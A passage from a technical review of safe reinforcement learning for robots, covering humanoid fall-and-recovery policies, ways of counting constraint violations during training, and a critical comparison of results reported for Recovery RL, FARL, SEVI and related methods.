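In *HiFAR*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise HumanUP's slowed-down motion for limiting how quickly the robot can recover. Their training also has two stages, but it starts with a simpler problem instead of a faster motion. The robot first learns to recover from falls onto its front or back, using only the joints that move it within a vertical plane. The second stage adds sideways hip movement, more varied falls and realistic limits on the motors. Attempts start from six postures taken from hand-designed recoveries, some of them nearly upright, so the policy can practise the end of the motion before it masters the beginning.

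HiFAR got a physical Booster T1, a humanoid 1.18 metres tall, up in all 20 attempts from its back and all 20 from its front, in under three seconds on average. In simulation, the robot always got up with 9.4 kilograms added to its 11.7-kilogram torso. With 11.7 kilograms added, it still got up every time from its front but never from its back.

Getting up faster can take more effort. Fu and colleagues compared HoST with their own controller on a simulated version of their larger robot, starting from random fallen postures. HoST succeeded in 99.9 per cent of attempts and took 1.57 seconds on average, compared with 98.3 per cent and 2.02 seconds for their controller. But HoST's joints did 10.7 kilojoules of mechanical work, compared with 3.1 for their controller, and HoST's peak torque was typically at the motors' limit.

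### Softening the fall as well

How a robot lands affects how it can get up. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one policy, FIRM, to do both. They filmed five falls and recoveries by people (two forwards, two sideways and one backwards), converted them to the G1's body and kept only a few key poses from each. For each demonstration, a policy learned to reach the poses in order, with penalties for hard collisions, sudden changes in momentum and rapidly changing contact forces. They switched the motors off for up to a second at the start of each training attempt so that the robot fell.

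If a robot only ever practises complete falls, it may respond to a small stumble by going down. Xu and colleagues therefore added shortcuts that connect an early moment of a fall to a later recovery pose at a similar body height. They trained a diffusion model on 4.5 million steps recorded from these policies, because diffusion models can represent several reactions to the same situation without averaging them. While the robot moves, a small network picks the most suitable key pose from a stored collection every five steps.

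In simulation, FIRM produced lower impact forces than letting the robot go limp, when forces on its base sometimes exceeded 400 newtons. The more elaborate parts of the system added little protection. The average peak force inside the joints was 41.2 newtons for FIRM and 42.4 for a policy that only followed the demonstrations, with standard deviations above 17 newtons.

Xu and colleagues also compared FIRM with HoST at standing up under a load. The table gives success rates in simulation.

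| Added load | Share of the robot's weight | HoST | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| 12 kg | 34% | 61% | 73% |
| 15 kg | 43% | 36% | 60% |
| 20 kg | 57% | 5% | 21% |

At 10 kilograms, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. FIRM copes better with heavier loads, though at 20 kilograms it still fails about four times in five. Images from these tests show the robot pushing harder with its arms as the load increases.

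On uneven ground, a simulated robot stood up in 93 per cent of attempts with FIRM and 23 per cent with HoST. FIRM's training included that terrain, whereas HoST trains a separate policy for each of its own terrains. On wavy ground, which FIRM's training did not include, the rates were 56 per cent for FIRM and 10 per cent for HoST.

Huang and colleagues reported that HoST stood up in five out of five attempts on flat ground with a real robot. But when Xu and colleagues ran it on their G1, it stood up once in ten attempts on a flat mat and never on a slippery surface, because its legs often crossed. HoST's policy works well in other laboratories' simulations, so the problem probably lies in the transfer to that particular robot. Huang and colleagues had also measured clear differences between simulated and real joint speeds, which they attribute to the motors' torque. FIRM succeeded in all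 ten attempts on the mat and eight of ten on the slippery surface, compared with ten and seven for the manufacturer's controller. On these easy surfaces, FIRM had almost no advantage over a fixed sequence.

### Getting up from under a table

A robot that falls beneath a table cannot stand up in its usual way, because it would hit the tabletop. It has to crawl out or push the obstacle aside first. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to do this without a camera or any other information about the obstacle. During training, however, the simulator used the obstacle's position to compute a reward.

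For each of the robot's 29 body parts, the reward calculation finds the shortest horizontal distance the part would have to move to clear the edge of a plate above it. A forearm that is 30 centimetres from one edge and 50 from another counts as 30. The covered depth is the sum of these distances over all parts. The robot earns reward when the covered depth falls below its lowest value so far in the attempt, so moving in and out repeatedly earns nothing extra. The reward does not depend on the direction of escape, or on whether the robot or the plate moved. It applies only while the robot is low and supports itself on its hands.

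Lu and colleagues first trained the policy on flat ground, then put half of the simulated robots under plates. Some plates could only move up and down, while others could slide or tip. The table shows success rates in simulation. HumanUP and HoST were trained without obstacles.

| Policy | Flat ground | Plate that can only be lifted | Freely moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanUP | 98% | 34% | 74% |
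| HoST | 99% | 60% | 81% |
| ROOF without the geometric reward | not reported | 19% | 83% |
| ROOF | 100% | 89% | 99% |

Without the geometric reward, ROOF did worse than HoST under the plate that could only be lifted, even though ROOF had trained under plates and HoST had not. ROOF's policy was still rewarded for getting out, but it seldom found how to do it.

On the real robot, ROOF succeeded in all 20 attempts on open ground and in 95 of 150 attempts (63 per cent) under seven arrangements of obstacles. It escaped from under a table in 27 of 35 attempts, usually a harder case than the training plates because the table could not move. Under a single loose board it succeeded in 10 of 13 attempts, well below the rate in simulation. It did worst under a board with a ladder, succeeding in 7 of 29 attempts. As the robot pushed upwards, an arm could slip between the rungs, and a rung hooked the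 forearm. The policy had trained with only one plate at a time, and its joint sensors cannot directly detect what is holding the arm.

### Which falls are still final

The safety critic in Recovery RL treats a violation as the end of the attempt, and SafeExplorer counts every fall. With a reliable get-up controller, however, many falls delay the robot by only a few seconds. *UniReLo* (2026) defines recovery as regaining the ability to carry on with the task, so a robot that stands up but cannot walk has not recovered. Under this definition, a robot lying on the ground can still recover if some sequence of movements gets it walking again.

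Fu and colleagues kicked their 64.5-kilogram robot 47 times while it was standing. It stayed up five times, and it fell and got up by itself 34 times. In the other eight cases, about one kick in six, the hardware's protection system shut the robot down before the controller could act. The controller therefore recovered from every fall in which it stayed active. When they kicked the robot while it was walking or running, it fell and then resumed its commanded motion four times, and the protection system shut it down once.

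A robot may also be unable to get up because its arm is trapped or because it keeps slipping on a slope or other surface. A broken part also prevents recovery, and a better get-up policy cannot change that. Xu and colleagues list bent joints and cracked housings among the possible results of a fall. Getting up puts further strain on the robot. In the hardest 5 per cent of ROOF's simulated trials under plates, the most heavily loaded joint spent at least about 16 seconds of the 23-second test near its torque limit while barely moving, which can overheat a motor.

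Some researchers therefore train a separate policy for the fall itself. *SafeFall* (2025) monitors the robot with a small network that predicts unavoidable falls. When it predicts one, a protective policy takes over to lengthen the impact, spread the force and keep fragile parts away from the ground. Recovery RL switches policies earlier, to try to avoid a failure. A false alarm in SafeFall might make the robot go down when it could have kept its balance.

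*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to protect the head, torso and pelvis by bracing the upper arms in a triangle and spreading the legs. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines such movements with padding. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way to fall, but a policy that imitated example motions learned to turn the robot so that its padded parts hit the ground first. The robot fell repeatedly without structural damage.

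## Counting constraint violations during training

An agent can have thousands of accidents while learning a safe final policy, as WCSAC did on the CarGoal1 driving task. Two methods can also reach similar success rates with different numbers of unsafe events during training. Shithil and Liu trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector in three-hour sessions. SERL, which ran without recovery, reached a final success rate of 71 per cent with an average of 56 unsafe events per session. Soft actor-critic with a penalty for violations reached 70 per cent with an average of 37.

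Accidents during simulated training suggest what the same learning process would do to a physical robot. When OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, researchers had no agreed way to count them. Some compared curves of the average cost during training by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, while others added up every entry into an unsafe state. OpenAI recommended reporting the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets the constraints, and the average cost over all of training, called the cost rate. The cost rate has to include everything the agent did while learning, because separate test attempts leave out the exploration that causes many of the accidents.

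### The measures in use

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task, taking 60,000 steps in total. It succeeds in 900 attempts and has collisions in nine. The recovery policy is in control for 3,000 steps. In the third column of the table, a collision ends the attempt. In the last column, the attempt continues after a collision, and each of the nine attempts contains two collisions of ten steps each.

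| Measure | What it counts | Collision ends the attempt | Attempt continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violations | separate violations since training began | 9 | 18 |
| Failure episodes | attempts with at least one violation | 9 | 9 |
| Failing state-action pairs | steps with a cost of 1 | 9 | 180 |
| Cost rate | total cost divided by total steps | 0.00015 | 0.003 |
| Takeover rate | share of steps under the recovery policy | 5% | 5% |
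| Success-to-violation ratio | (successes + 1) / (violations + 1) | 90.1 | 47.4 |

In Recovery RL, a violation ends the attempt, so a light touch and a collision that jams the arm each count as one violation. Safety Gym adds cost for as long as the robot stays in a hazard, so a long violation counts more than a short one.

The unit can change within a single paper. For FARL, Li and colleagues counted failure episodes over a million steps in simulation, but failing state-action pairs over 50 episodes on the real robot. If a robot episode continues after the ball has rolled out of bounds, every further step adds to the count. The headline reduction of 73.1 per cent comes from the robot, while the average reduction in simulation was 43.6 per cent. Because the units differ, these figures do not show that FARL works better on hardware.

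The simulated totals also come without the number of episodes, so FARL's 3,393 failure episodes on Fragile Push Wall could be half of its attempts or nearly all of them. Li and colleagues compared FARL with three established safe learning algorithms, which earned far less reward, but they reported only average return for those algorithms, so it is unclear whether they failed more or less often than FARL.

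### Violations per step, per attempt and per hour

The cost rate can be used to compare training runs of different lengths, but it depends on how long a step lasts. In the SafeExplorer experiments, Daneshmand and colleagues counted an average of 866 falls in 8 million steps for Ant and 830 falls in 16 million steps for the Unitree Go1. Ant fell about twice as often per step, but its steps last 0.05 seconds and the Go1's last 0.01 seconds. Per hour of robot time, Ant fell about 8 times and the Go1 about 19 times.

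Training for a fixed number of steps also gives an agent that fails quickly more chances to fail, because each fall starts a new attempt. On the Go1, CPO fell 37,364 times in 16 million steps, or once every 428 steps on average, although an attempt could last 1,000 steps. By the end of training, 96 per cent of attempts ended in a fall, while the designers had set a limit of 5 per cent. If training had lasted for 16,000 attempts instead, CPO could have fallen at most 16,000 times.

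The cost rate does not show when violations happened. An agent with 5,000 violations in the first tenth of training and none afterwards has the same cost rate as one whose 5,000 violations are spread evenly over training. The two agents differ in the cost of their final policies, which is a reason to report that cost alongside the cost rate.

The takeover rate is the share of steps on which the recovery policy is in control, and a robot with a higher rate can still have fewer takeovers. In SafeExplorer's training, the recovery controller was in control for 7.8 per cent of HalfCheetah's steps and 27.6 per cent of Ant's. In one logged run for each robot, it took over 80,546 times on HalfCheetah and 16,366 times on Ant, whose recoveries lasted about 30 times as long on average. The number of takeovers is more useful if each handover strains the motors, while the takeover rate is more useful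 if the concern is lost practice time.

### The ratio of successes to violations

Thananjeyan and colleagues combined safety and task performance in one number:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Both totals run from the start of online training, and a higher ratio is better. Adding one to each total prevents division by zero when there are no violations. The table shows the ratio for several possible training runs.

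| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 450 | 450 | 1 |
| 90 | 0 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 100.5 |
| 900 | 9 | 90.1 |
| 900 | 1 | 450.5 |
| 900 | 0 | 901 |

The ratio is 1 for an agent that does nothing, the same as for one that has a violation for every success. With 900 successes, a single violation cuts the ratio in half and nine cut it to a tenth. A run with 200 successes and one violation therefore scores higher than a run with 900 successes and nine violations, although some users would prefer the robot with 900 successes. The ratio is also the same for 90 successes without a violation as for about 900 successes with nine.

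Runs with no violations have such high ratios that one lucky run can dominate an average. If two runs each have 900 successes, but one has no violations and the other has nine, their ratios are 901 and 90.1, which average about 496. Adding up their successes and violations before computing the ratio gives 1,801 / 10, or about 180.

The ratio also depends on when training stops. Suppose an agent commits 50 violations early in training and none afterwards. Its ratio is 19.6 after 1,000 successes and 196 after 10,000, although its behaviour has not changed.

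Thananjeyan and colleagues published the separate totals in a supplement. On the block task with a moving obstacle, for example, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next-best method, which its ratio alone does not show. The paper's reward curves also need careful reading, because they leave out every episode with a violation. If an agent violates a constraint in 90 per cent of its episodes, the curve covers only the other 10 per cent.

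### Stopping the count when the robot has learned

A robot's owner may mainly want to know how many accidents it will have before it can do the job. Daneshmand and colleagues measure this as falls-to-success, the number of falls before the average reward reaches a set threshold and stays there for a while. In the middle half of SafeExplorer's runs, Ant reached its threshold after 24 falls on average. Over all runs and all of training it fell 866 times, so most of its falls came after it met the threshold. One possible reason is that the safe region grew during training, leaving the task policy in control in more dangerous positions.

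How the methods compare can depend on the reward threshold that defines success. At the lowest threshold for HalfCheetah, a reward of 2,400, the Lagrangian version of PPO succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall each, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine runs after about eight falls each. At thresholds of 2,850 and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer.

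Some runs never reach the threshold. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore report how many runs succeeded and treat the falls in the others as a lower bound. They don't simply use the total number of falls in the unsuccessful runs, because a policy that stands still and never falls would then look safest. On Ant, none of the five other methods reached the threshold of 2,250 in any run.

### Accidents outside the official count

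Recovery RL learns from violations staged before online training begins, and the ratio of successes to violations leaves them out. The recordings for Object Extraction contain 363 violating states, some of which may belong to the same violation. If each state counted as a separate violation, a run with 900 successes and nine online violations would score 901 / 373, or 2.4, instead of 90.1. A reward-penalty agent, which needs no such recordings, would score 8.9 with 900 successes and 100 violations.

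Counting all the staged accidents against one run overstates its violations if several runs share the recordings. If ten runs share them, the accidents add about 36 violations to each run, and the ratio becomes 19.5. The staged accidents may also do less harm, since a person can supervise them and use cheap objects. The surgical robot's recordings, though, contain 649 violating states from a physical arm.

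SEVI's count also leaves out some failures. Shithil and Liu counted an average of 15 unsafe events in each USB training session, but they had already used 50 failed attempts to set the thresholds for risk and uncertainty. Adding all 50 to a single session gives 65, more than SERL's 56. Dividing them among the three sessions gives about 32 per session, still well below SERL. The recordings used to train the critic included further failures.

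For SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues counted the falls from training the recovery controllers, which lowered the reduction in falls on Ant from a factor of 43 to 2.0. They stopped counting when they saved the controller they later used, although its training continued. Counting falls to the end of that training lowers the factor to 1.7.

### Accidents during tuning

Each setting a researcher tries requires another training run, which has its own violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned all methods to maximise the ratio they reported. This treats the methods alike, but it favours settings that avoid the last few violations, even if they achieve far fewer successes. The best of several noisy results also tends to be a lucky one, so the reported ratio can be too high unless the final runs use new random seeds.

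Daneshmand and colleagues show that the number of violations can depend heavily on whether a method is tuned for reward or for safety. They varied a SafeExplorer setting that controls how strongly the task policy imitates successful recoveries. In their HalfCheetah tests, the value with the highest reward led to 142 falls, and a value ten times smaller led to 33. They chose the smaller value because they cared more about avoiding falls.

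They also tuned two competing methods on the Go1, with 59 training runs across six settings. Multiplying each setting's average falls by its number of runs gives a total of about 168,000 falls, compared with 830 in one SafeExplorer run. Nobody could tune a physical robot this way, so a method that works only after such a search would be much less safe than its final run suggests.

### What a few runs can show

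A test without violations does not prove that the violation rate is zero. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

Shithil and Liu tested each final policy on the real arm in 50 attempts. Even if all 50 had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been about 6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A USB attempt can last 12 seconds, so this could take ten hours, excluding resets, which is longer than the nine hours of training each method received.

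The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. The HoST controller stood up in all five of its developers' attempts on flat ground, a result that is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent by the exact formula, but it failed nine times out of ten on another laboratory's robot.

Small counts are uncertain even when they are above zero. If violations are independent, a count of nine is compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17. With 900 successes, the ratio of 90.1 could then correspond to a long-run value between about 50 and 177.

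One bad update during training can lead to hundreds of falls, so violations are not independent. Daneshmand and colleagues trained PPO with recovery and relabelled actions on HalfCheetah in two batches of ten runs with identical settings. The first batch averaged 1,298 falls per run and the second averaged 2,852. If falls were independent, the standard deviation between runs in the first batch would be about 36, but it was 2,492. On the Go1, ten runs with the same settings ranged from 523 to 6,916 falls.

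The number of training runs therefore matters more than the number of steps. SafeExplorer's 255-fold reduction on HalfCheetah, from ten runs per method, has a 95 per cent interval of 148 to 491. Researchers usually have only a few runs on physical robots. Thananjeyan and colleagues used three per method, as did Shithil and Liu. Even if two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other by chance one time in ten.

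### What a comparable report would state

Comparing two methods requires the number of violations and the number of attempts, steps and hours of robot time for each. A paper should state whether a long collision counts once or at every step, and whether it ends the attempt. It should report successes and violations separately, because the two counts can't be recovered from their ratio. Violations staged for recordings, caused while training a recovery policy or caused during tuning also need separate totals, along with the number of training runs that shared them. Results for each run would show whether a few were much worse than the average.

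SafeExplorer's published figures for Ant are nearly complete. They include the falls during training and their spread between runs, the hours of robot time that the training represents, and the falls from training the recovery controller. They also include the share of steps in which the controller took over, the share of recoveries that ended in a fall, and the number of falls when the trained policy ran without the controller. However, the overall total leaves out falls from the runs that tested SafeExplorer's own settings.

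## Reported gains on navigation and manipulation tasks

Most of the evidence on navigation and manipulation comes from Recovery RL (2020), FARL (2026) and SEVI (2026). Their headline gains are not directly comparable. Recovery RL compares its ratio of successes to violations with that of single-policy methods, FARL reports a reduction in failures relative to training without recovery, and SEVI reports a reduction in unsafe events relative to another recovery system.

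### Recovery RL against single-policy methods

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. In Navigation 1 and 2, a point moves with some random noise through a plane and has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or the edge of the workspace. In the maze, it has to get from the left corridor to a target in the right one. In a shorter maze, the agent sees only camera images. In Object Extraction, a gripper lifts a red block, and a second version of this task adds another arm that moves in and out of the workspace.

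One baseline ignored the constraints, and the other five were established safe-learning methods. Three of these were a reward penalty, a Lagrangian method and SQRL. The fourth, risk-sensitive policy optimisation, lowers the multiplier λ to zero during training, so the agent starts out cautious and takes more risks later. The fifth, reward-constrained policy optimisation, subtracts λ times the critic's risk estimate from the reward, which penalises dangerous actions before an accident happens.

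All the methods trained their task policy with soft actor-critic. Recovery RL and the four baselines that use a safety critic used the same critic, pretrained on the same recorded accidents. Comparing them therefore tests whether it is better to use the critic's estimates to train a single policy or to decide when a second policy takes over. The agent with a reward penalty did not use the recorded accidents, so it started with less information.

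Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method. The earlier methods typically completed the tasks about as often but had many more violations. When violations are few, avoiding even a few more raises the ratio sharply, so a factor of 20 does not mean 20 times fewer violations. In Object Extraction, the model-based version had both the most successes and the fewest violations, so its advantage there does not depend on the ratio. The model-free version did much worse on the block tasks.

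In the moving-arm task, Recovery RL was safer than the next-best method but succeeded less often. This was the only simulated task in which it did not reach good solutions faster than the other methods, judged by episodes without a violation. One possible reason is that avoiding the arm leaves the gripper less time to reach the block.

On the physical surgical robot, the tip of the arm had to move from either of two starting positions to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the red obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was three times that of the next-best method. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran only two alternatives on the robot, the unconstrained agent and the Lagrangian one, with three runs each. The unconstrained agent never made progress from the harder starting position. They did not test the reward penalty on the robot, although they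 had included it in simulation because it was surprisingly effective.

In another experiment on the same robot, the arm had to avoid an invisible forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the two alternatives.

### FARL on pushing and ball-kicking

Li and colleagues started from a robot policy that had already learned a task from 20 imperfect demonstrations, then improved it by practice. They built four simulated tasks in which a typical mistake would require a person to step in:

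- **Bounded Push:** the robot pushes a puck to a target without letting it leave the workspace.
- **Bounded Soccer:** the robot hits a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds.
- **Fragile Push Wall:** the robot pushes a fragile object to a target behind a wall without hitting the wall.
- **Obstructed Push:** the robot pushes an object past a vase without touching the vase.

The main baseline was Uni-O4, the algorithm that FARL extends. Uni-O4 improves the same kind of pretrained policy with PPO but does nothing to avoid failures. During a million practice steps, FARL had 43.6 per cent fewer failed episodes on average, and 65.8 per cent fewer in the best case. Its final returns were similar or higher.

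Part of this gain comes from the recovery policy itself. When Li and colleagues kept the recovery policy but replaced FARL's critic with a Recovery RL-style critic, failures increased in every task. FARL had 26 per cent fewer failures than this version, averaged over the four tasks. Combining the two averages suggests that recovery with the Recovery RL-style critic would have had roughly a quarter fewer failures than Uni-O4. This is an estimate, because the benefit of each part varies between tasks.

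FARL still failed in 879 episodes of Bounded Soccer and 3,393 of Fragile Push Wall. The physical robot in the FARL experiments chose five actions per second, and at that speed a million steps would take about 56 hours. A person would have to step in about every four minutes in the soccer task and every minute in the wall task.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with three constrained methods: PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, P3O (PPO with a penalty term) and CPO. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over three runs.

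| Task | FARL | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | P3O | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 4,594 ± 51 | 421 ± 841 | 95 ± 62 | 156 ± 212 |
| Bounded Soccer | 2,277 ± 554 | 405 ± 335 | 599 ± 654 | 693 ± 268 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,220 ± 67 | 269 ± 696 | −279 ± 531 | −995 ± 1,140 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,227 ± 12 | 544 ± 388 | 456 ± 349 | 47 ± 37 |

Li and colleagues report an average advantage of over 800 per cent for FARL, but that percentage means little because some of the baselines' returns are close to zero or negative. They suggest that the constrained methods pull the policy away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The comparison has no failure counts for these methods, so it shows only that they are worse at the task.

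FARL's theory offers a reason why safety could also improve task performance. Let p be the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, δ the average advantage of safe actions over risky ones for the task, and ε the probability that the recovery policy's action is itself risky. The paper's theorem says that replacing risky actions improves the policy by at least

p · δ · (1 − ε)

more than ordinary training, minus a term proportional to ε. This assumes that safe actions are better for the task on average, which is plausible when a failure makes success impossible. The proof also needs the recovery policy's actions to be as useful for the task as the average safe action. A recovery that simply backs away from the goal may not be.

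FARL also trains its task policy on the recovery policy's actions as if the task policy had chosen them. Daneshmand and colleagues showed that this biases PPO-style updates, though it did not obviously reduce FARL's returns.

### FARL on a physical arm

On a Franka robot arm, Li and colleagues compared FARL with Uni-O4 over 50 practice episodes per task. The robot pushed an object around a wall, pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path, and kicked a ball across uneven turf. FARL reduced failures, counted by step rather than by episode, by 73.1 per cent on average. The table shows the average return before and after practice.

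| Task | Uni-O4, before | Uni-O4, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push around a wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Push past a moving flower | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Kick a ball on turf | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The paper also reports an average performance gain of 11.3 per cent, which matches FARL's improvement over its own starting point, averaged over the three tasks. Uni-O4 improved by 15.0 per cent by the same calculation, so the figure is not evidence that recovery helped the robot learn.

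Comparing the final returns is fairer to FARL. It finished 25 per cent ahead with the flower, 4 per cent ahead with the ball and 1 per cent behind with the wall. But it started ahead in all three tasks. The recovery policy may already have been active when the researchers measured the starting returns, or this early lead may be due to chance, since those returns had standard deviations above 120. The safest conclusion is that FARL had far fewer failures and performed the tasks about as well.

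### SEVI and the value of a better critic

Shithil and Liu designed their comparison to separate the effect of the critic from that of the recovery policy. One baseline pairs a standard SQRL-style critic with the same recovery policy as SEVI. SERL, soft actor-critic, and soft actor-critic with a penalty for violations serve as baselines without a recovery policy.

In simulation, each method was trained five times, and each final policy was tested in 20 attempts. On the real robot, each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table shows the final policy's success rate and the average number of unsafe events during training.

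| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 67%; 270 | 52%; 450 | 71%; 56 |
| Soft actor-critic | 63%; 298 | 49%; 467 | 61%; 49 |
| Soft actor-critic with a penalty | 71%; 281 | 55%; 410 | 70%; 37 |
| Recovery with a standard critic | 75%; 220 | 61%; 358 | 68%; 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 77%; 234 | 63%; 360 | 66%; 32 |
| SEVI | 81%; 154 | 67%; 310 | 83%; 15 |

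On the USB task, the average number of unsafe events fell from 56 with SERL to 35 with recovery and a standard critic, and to 15 with SEVI. The recovery policy and SEVI's better critic therefore each account for about half of the reduction. On Block Plucking, recovery with a standard critic removed 50 unsafe events and SEVI removed another 66. On Transport Nut, recovery removed 92 and SEVI another 48. Adding any recovery policy reduced unsafe events by 19 to 38 per cent, and SEVI reduced the remainder by 13 to 57 per cent.

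SEVI's improvement depends on its uncertainty estimate. When only its risk estimate could trigger a takeover, SEVI had about as many unsafe events as the standard critic, and slightly more on Block Plucking. Adding the uncertainty trigger cut unsafe events from 32 to 16 with one USB recovery behaviour and from 33 to 15 with the other. The choice of recovery behaviour therefore mattered much less than the timing of its use.

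On the real robot, recovery with a standard critic was hardly better than a simple penalty, and the differences in success and unsafe events were well within the variation between runs. The penalised agent also did not need the 200 recovery demonstrations that a person recorded for the recovery policy. In the two simulated tasks, recovery was clearly better than the penalty on both measures.

SEVI also learned faster in the one USB training run for which Shithil and Liu published curves. After 175 minutes, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time and needed 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 69 per cent and 11.4 seconds for recovery with a standard critic. Early in training, control sometimes switched back and forth between the task and recovery policies when the task policy kept proposing actions that the critic rejected. The recovery policy took over less often as the task policy improved.

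SEVI still had unsafe events often enough to need supervision. It averaged 15 in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, compared with about one every three minutes for SERL. On Transport Nut, it had 310.

### Recovery RL in other researchers' tests

Outside researchers have tested Recovery RL or variants of it only on tasks other than the original block-lifting and surgical ones. These tests check whether the method works elsewhere, but they do not replicate the original results.

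On the Safety Gym navigation tasks, the variant Zhang and colleagues tested was much safer during training than soft actor-critic but often failed to learn the task. On PointGoal1, the Lagrangian method WCSAC ended with a higher reward and a safer final policy, although it had many more violations during training.

The researchers also added the variant's pretrained critic and recovery policy to a fully trained soft actor-critic policy. The table shows the average reward and violation rate over 500 test episodes, and the share of steps taken by the recovery policy.

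| Task | Soft actor-critic alone | With the Recovery RL variant | Steps under recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8; 4.3% | 2.4; 0% | 42% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4; 51.9% | 1.9; 0.4% | 67% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6; 75.3% | 5.5; 11.6% | 55% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7; 73.0% | 0.1; 3.4% | 61% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0; 90.8% | 0.8; 0% | 99% |

The Recovery RL variant prevented most violations, but it also kept the robot from doing most of the task. In DoggoGoal1, the recovery policy controlled the robot almost all the time. This is strong evidence that a recovery zone can be far too large, though it may exaggerate the problem in the original Recovery RL, whose critic accounts for takeovers. With the critic and recovery policy from DEA-RRL, the same soft actor-critic policy kept a reward of 18.8 in DynamicEnv, with violations in 3.2 per cent of episodes.

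Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, ran Recovery RL on four small balancing tasks where the best behaviour is mostly close to failure. In Tilt, a pendulum earns the most reward near the largest angle at which its motor can still hold it up. In Swing, a cart must swing a pole as far as possible without letting it reach the horizontal. They gave Recovery RL 40,000 recorded steps, did not count the accidents in those recordings, and tuned it using the procedure from the Recovery RL paper.

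Over four runs per method, Recovery RL had about as many violations as soft actor-critic on three of the tasks. On Swing, it had more violations than soft actor-critic or SQRL and did not learn a useful policy. On the cart-moving task, though, Recovery RL learned faster than soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic was also trained to avoid violations, because each one reduced its reward by 30 points, a value Luo and Ma chose because soft actor-critic performed best with it.

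The paper's own method, CRABS, had no violations in any of the four tasks. It learns a function h that is positive at the starting state and negative in every forbidden state. It also learns several models of the dynamics, and adjusts h and the policy until, from any state with h ≥ 0, the models predict only next states with h ≥ 0. If the models are accurate enough, the agent stays in the region where h ≥ 0 and never enters a forbidden state.

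CRABS also uses takeovers. It samples several exploratory actions and falls back on a safeguard policy if none keeps the agent in the region. The result therefore shows an alternative to learning the zone from accidents, but is not evidence against takeovers in general. CRABS needs a safe starting policy and an exact description of the forbidden states, and Luo and Ma tested it only on problems with two to four state variables.

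### A calculated penalty instead of a recovery policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the model-free version of Recovery RL with SMBPO, which has a single policy and a penalty. SMBPO trains partly on short simulated runs from a learned model, and it calculates the penalty instead of tuning it. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, and that the agent receives −C at every step after the violation. Even with the highest reward, r_max, at every step until then, its return is at most

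(r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H) / (1 − γ)

A safe action is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. The agent will therefore always prefer the safe action if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C only has to exceed about 0.11. At that value, the total penalty after a violation is C / (1 − γ), or about 11, while a perfect run is worth 100. This assumes that the model predicts the danger correctly.

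The tests of SMBPO covered four simulated walking and running robots, with five runs per method, and used the public code for Recovery RL. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than Recovery RL and the other model-free methods, with far fewer violations. Some of this advantage comes from the learned model, because an agent that also practises in the model needs fewer steps in the actual environment. The same algorithm without a penalty learned about as efficiently but had more violations.

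The comparison leaves out the model-based version of Recovery RL, which did better on the original block tasks. SMBPO also needs a function that detects whether any simulated state is unsafe, which is hard to write for a robot that receives only images. Luo and Ma worked on both SMBPO and CRABS, so the two unfavourable results are not fully independent.

*RECREG* compares its method with Recovery RL and other baselines on grid worlds, a simplified Pacman and other small problems, with ten runs per method. The designer sets a minimum probability that an episode stays safe. RECREG met this target in almost all cases, while the baselines met it less reliably and often earned less reward when they did.

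RECREG also has a task policy and a backup policy, so its success supports the general approach. But it gives blocked actions a value of zero, whereas Recovery RL credits them with whatever rewards follow the backup policy's takeover. Rewards in RECREG's theory are never negative, so a blocked action can't be valued above an allowed one.

*RECREG* attributes Recovery RL's weaker results to an overcautious recovery zone, but it describes the critic inconsistently. In one passage the critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together, as in the original algorithm, and in another it evaluates only the task policy. If the experiments used the second version, the baseline would have the same flaw as the Safety Gym variant, and its caution would be weaker evidence about the original algorithm.
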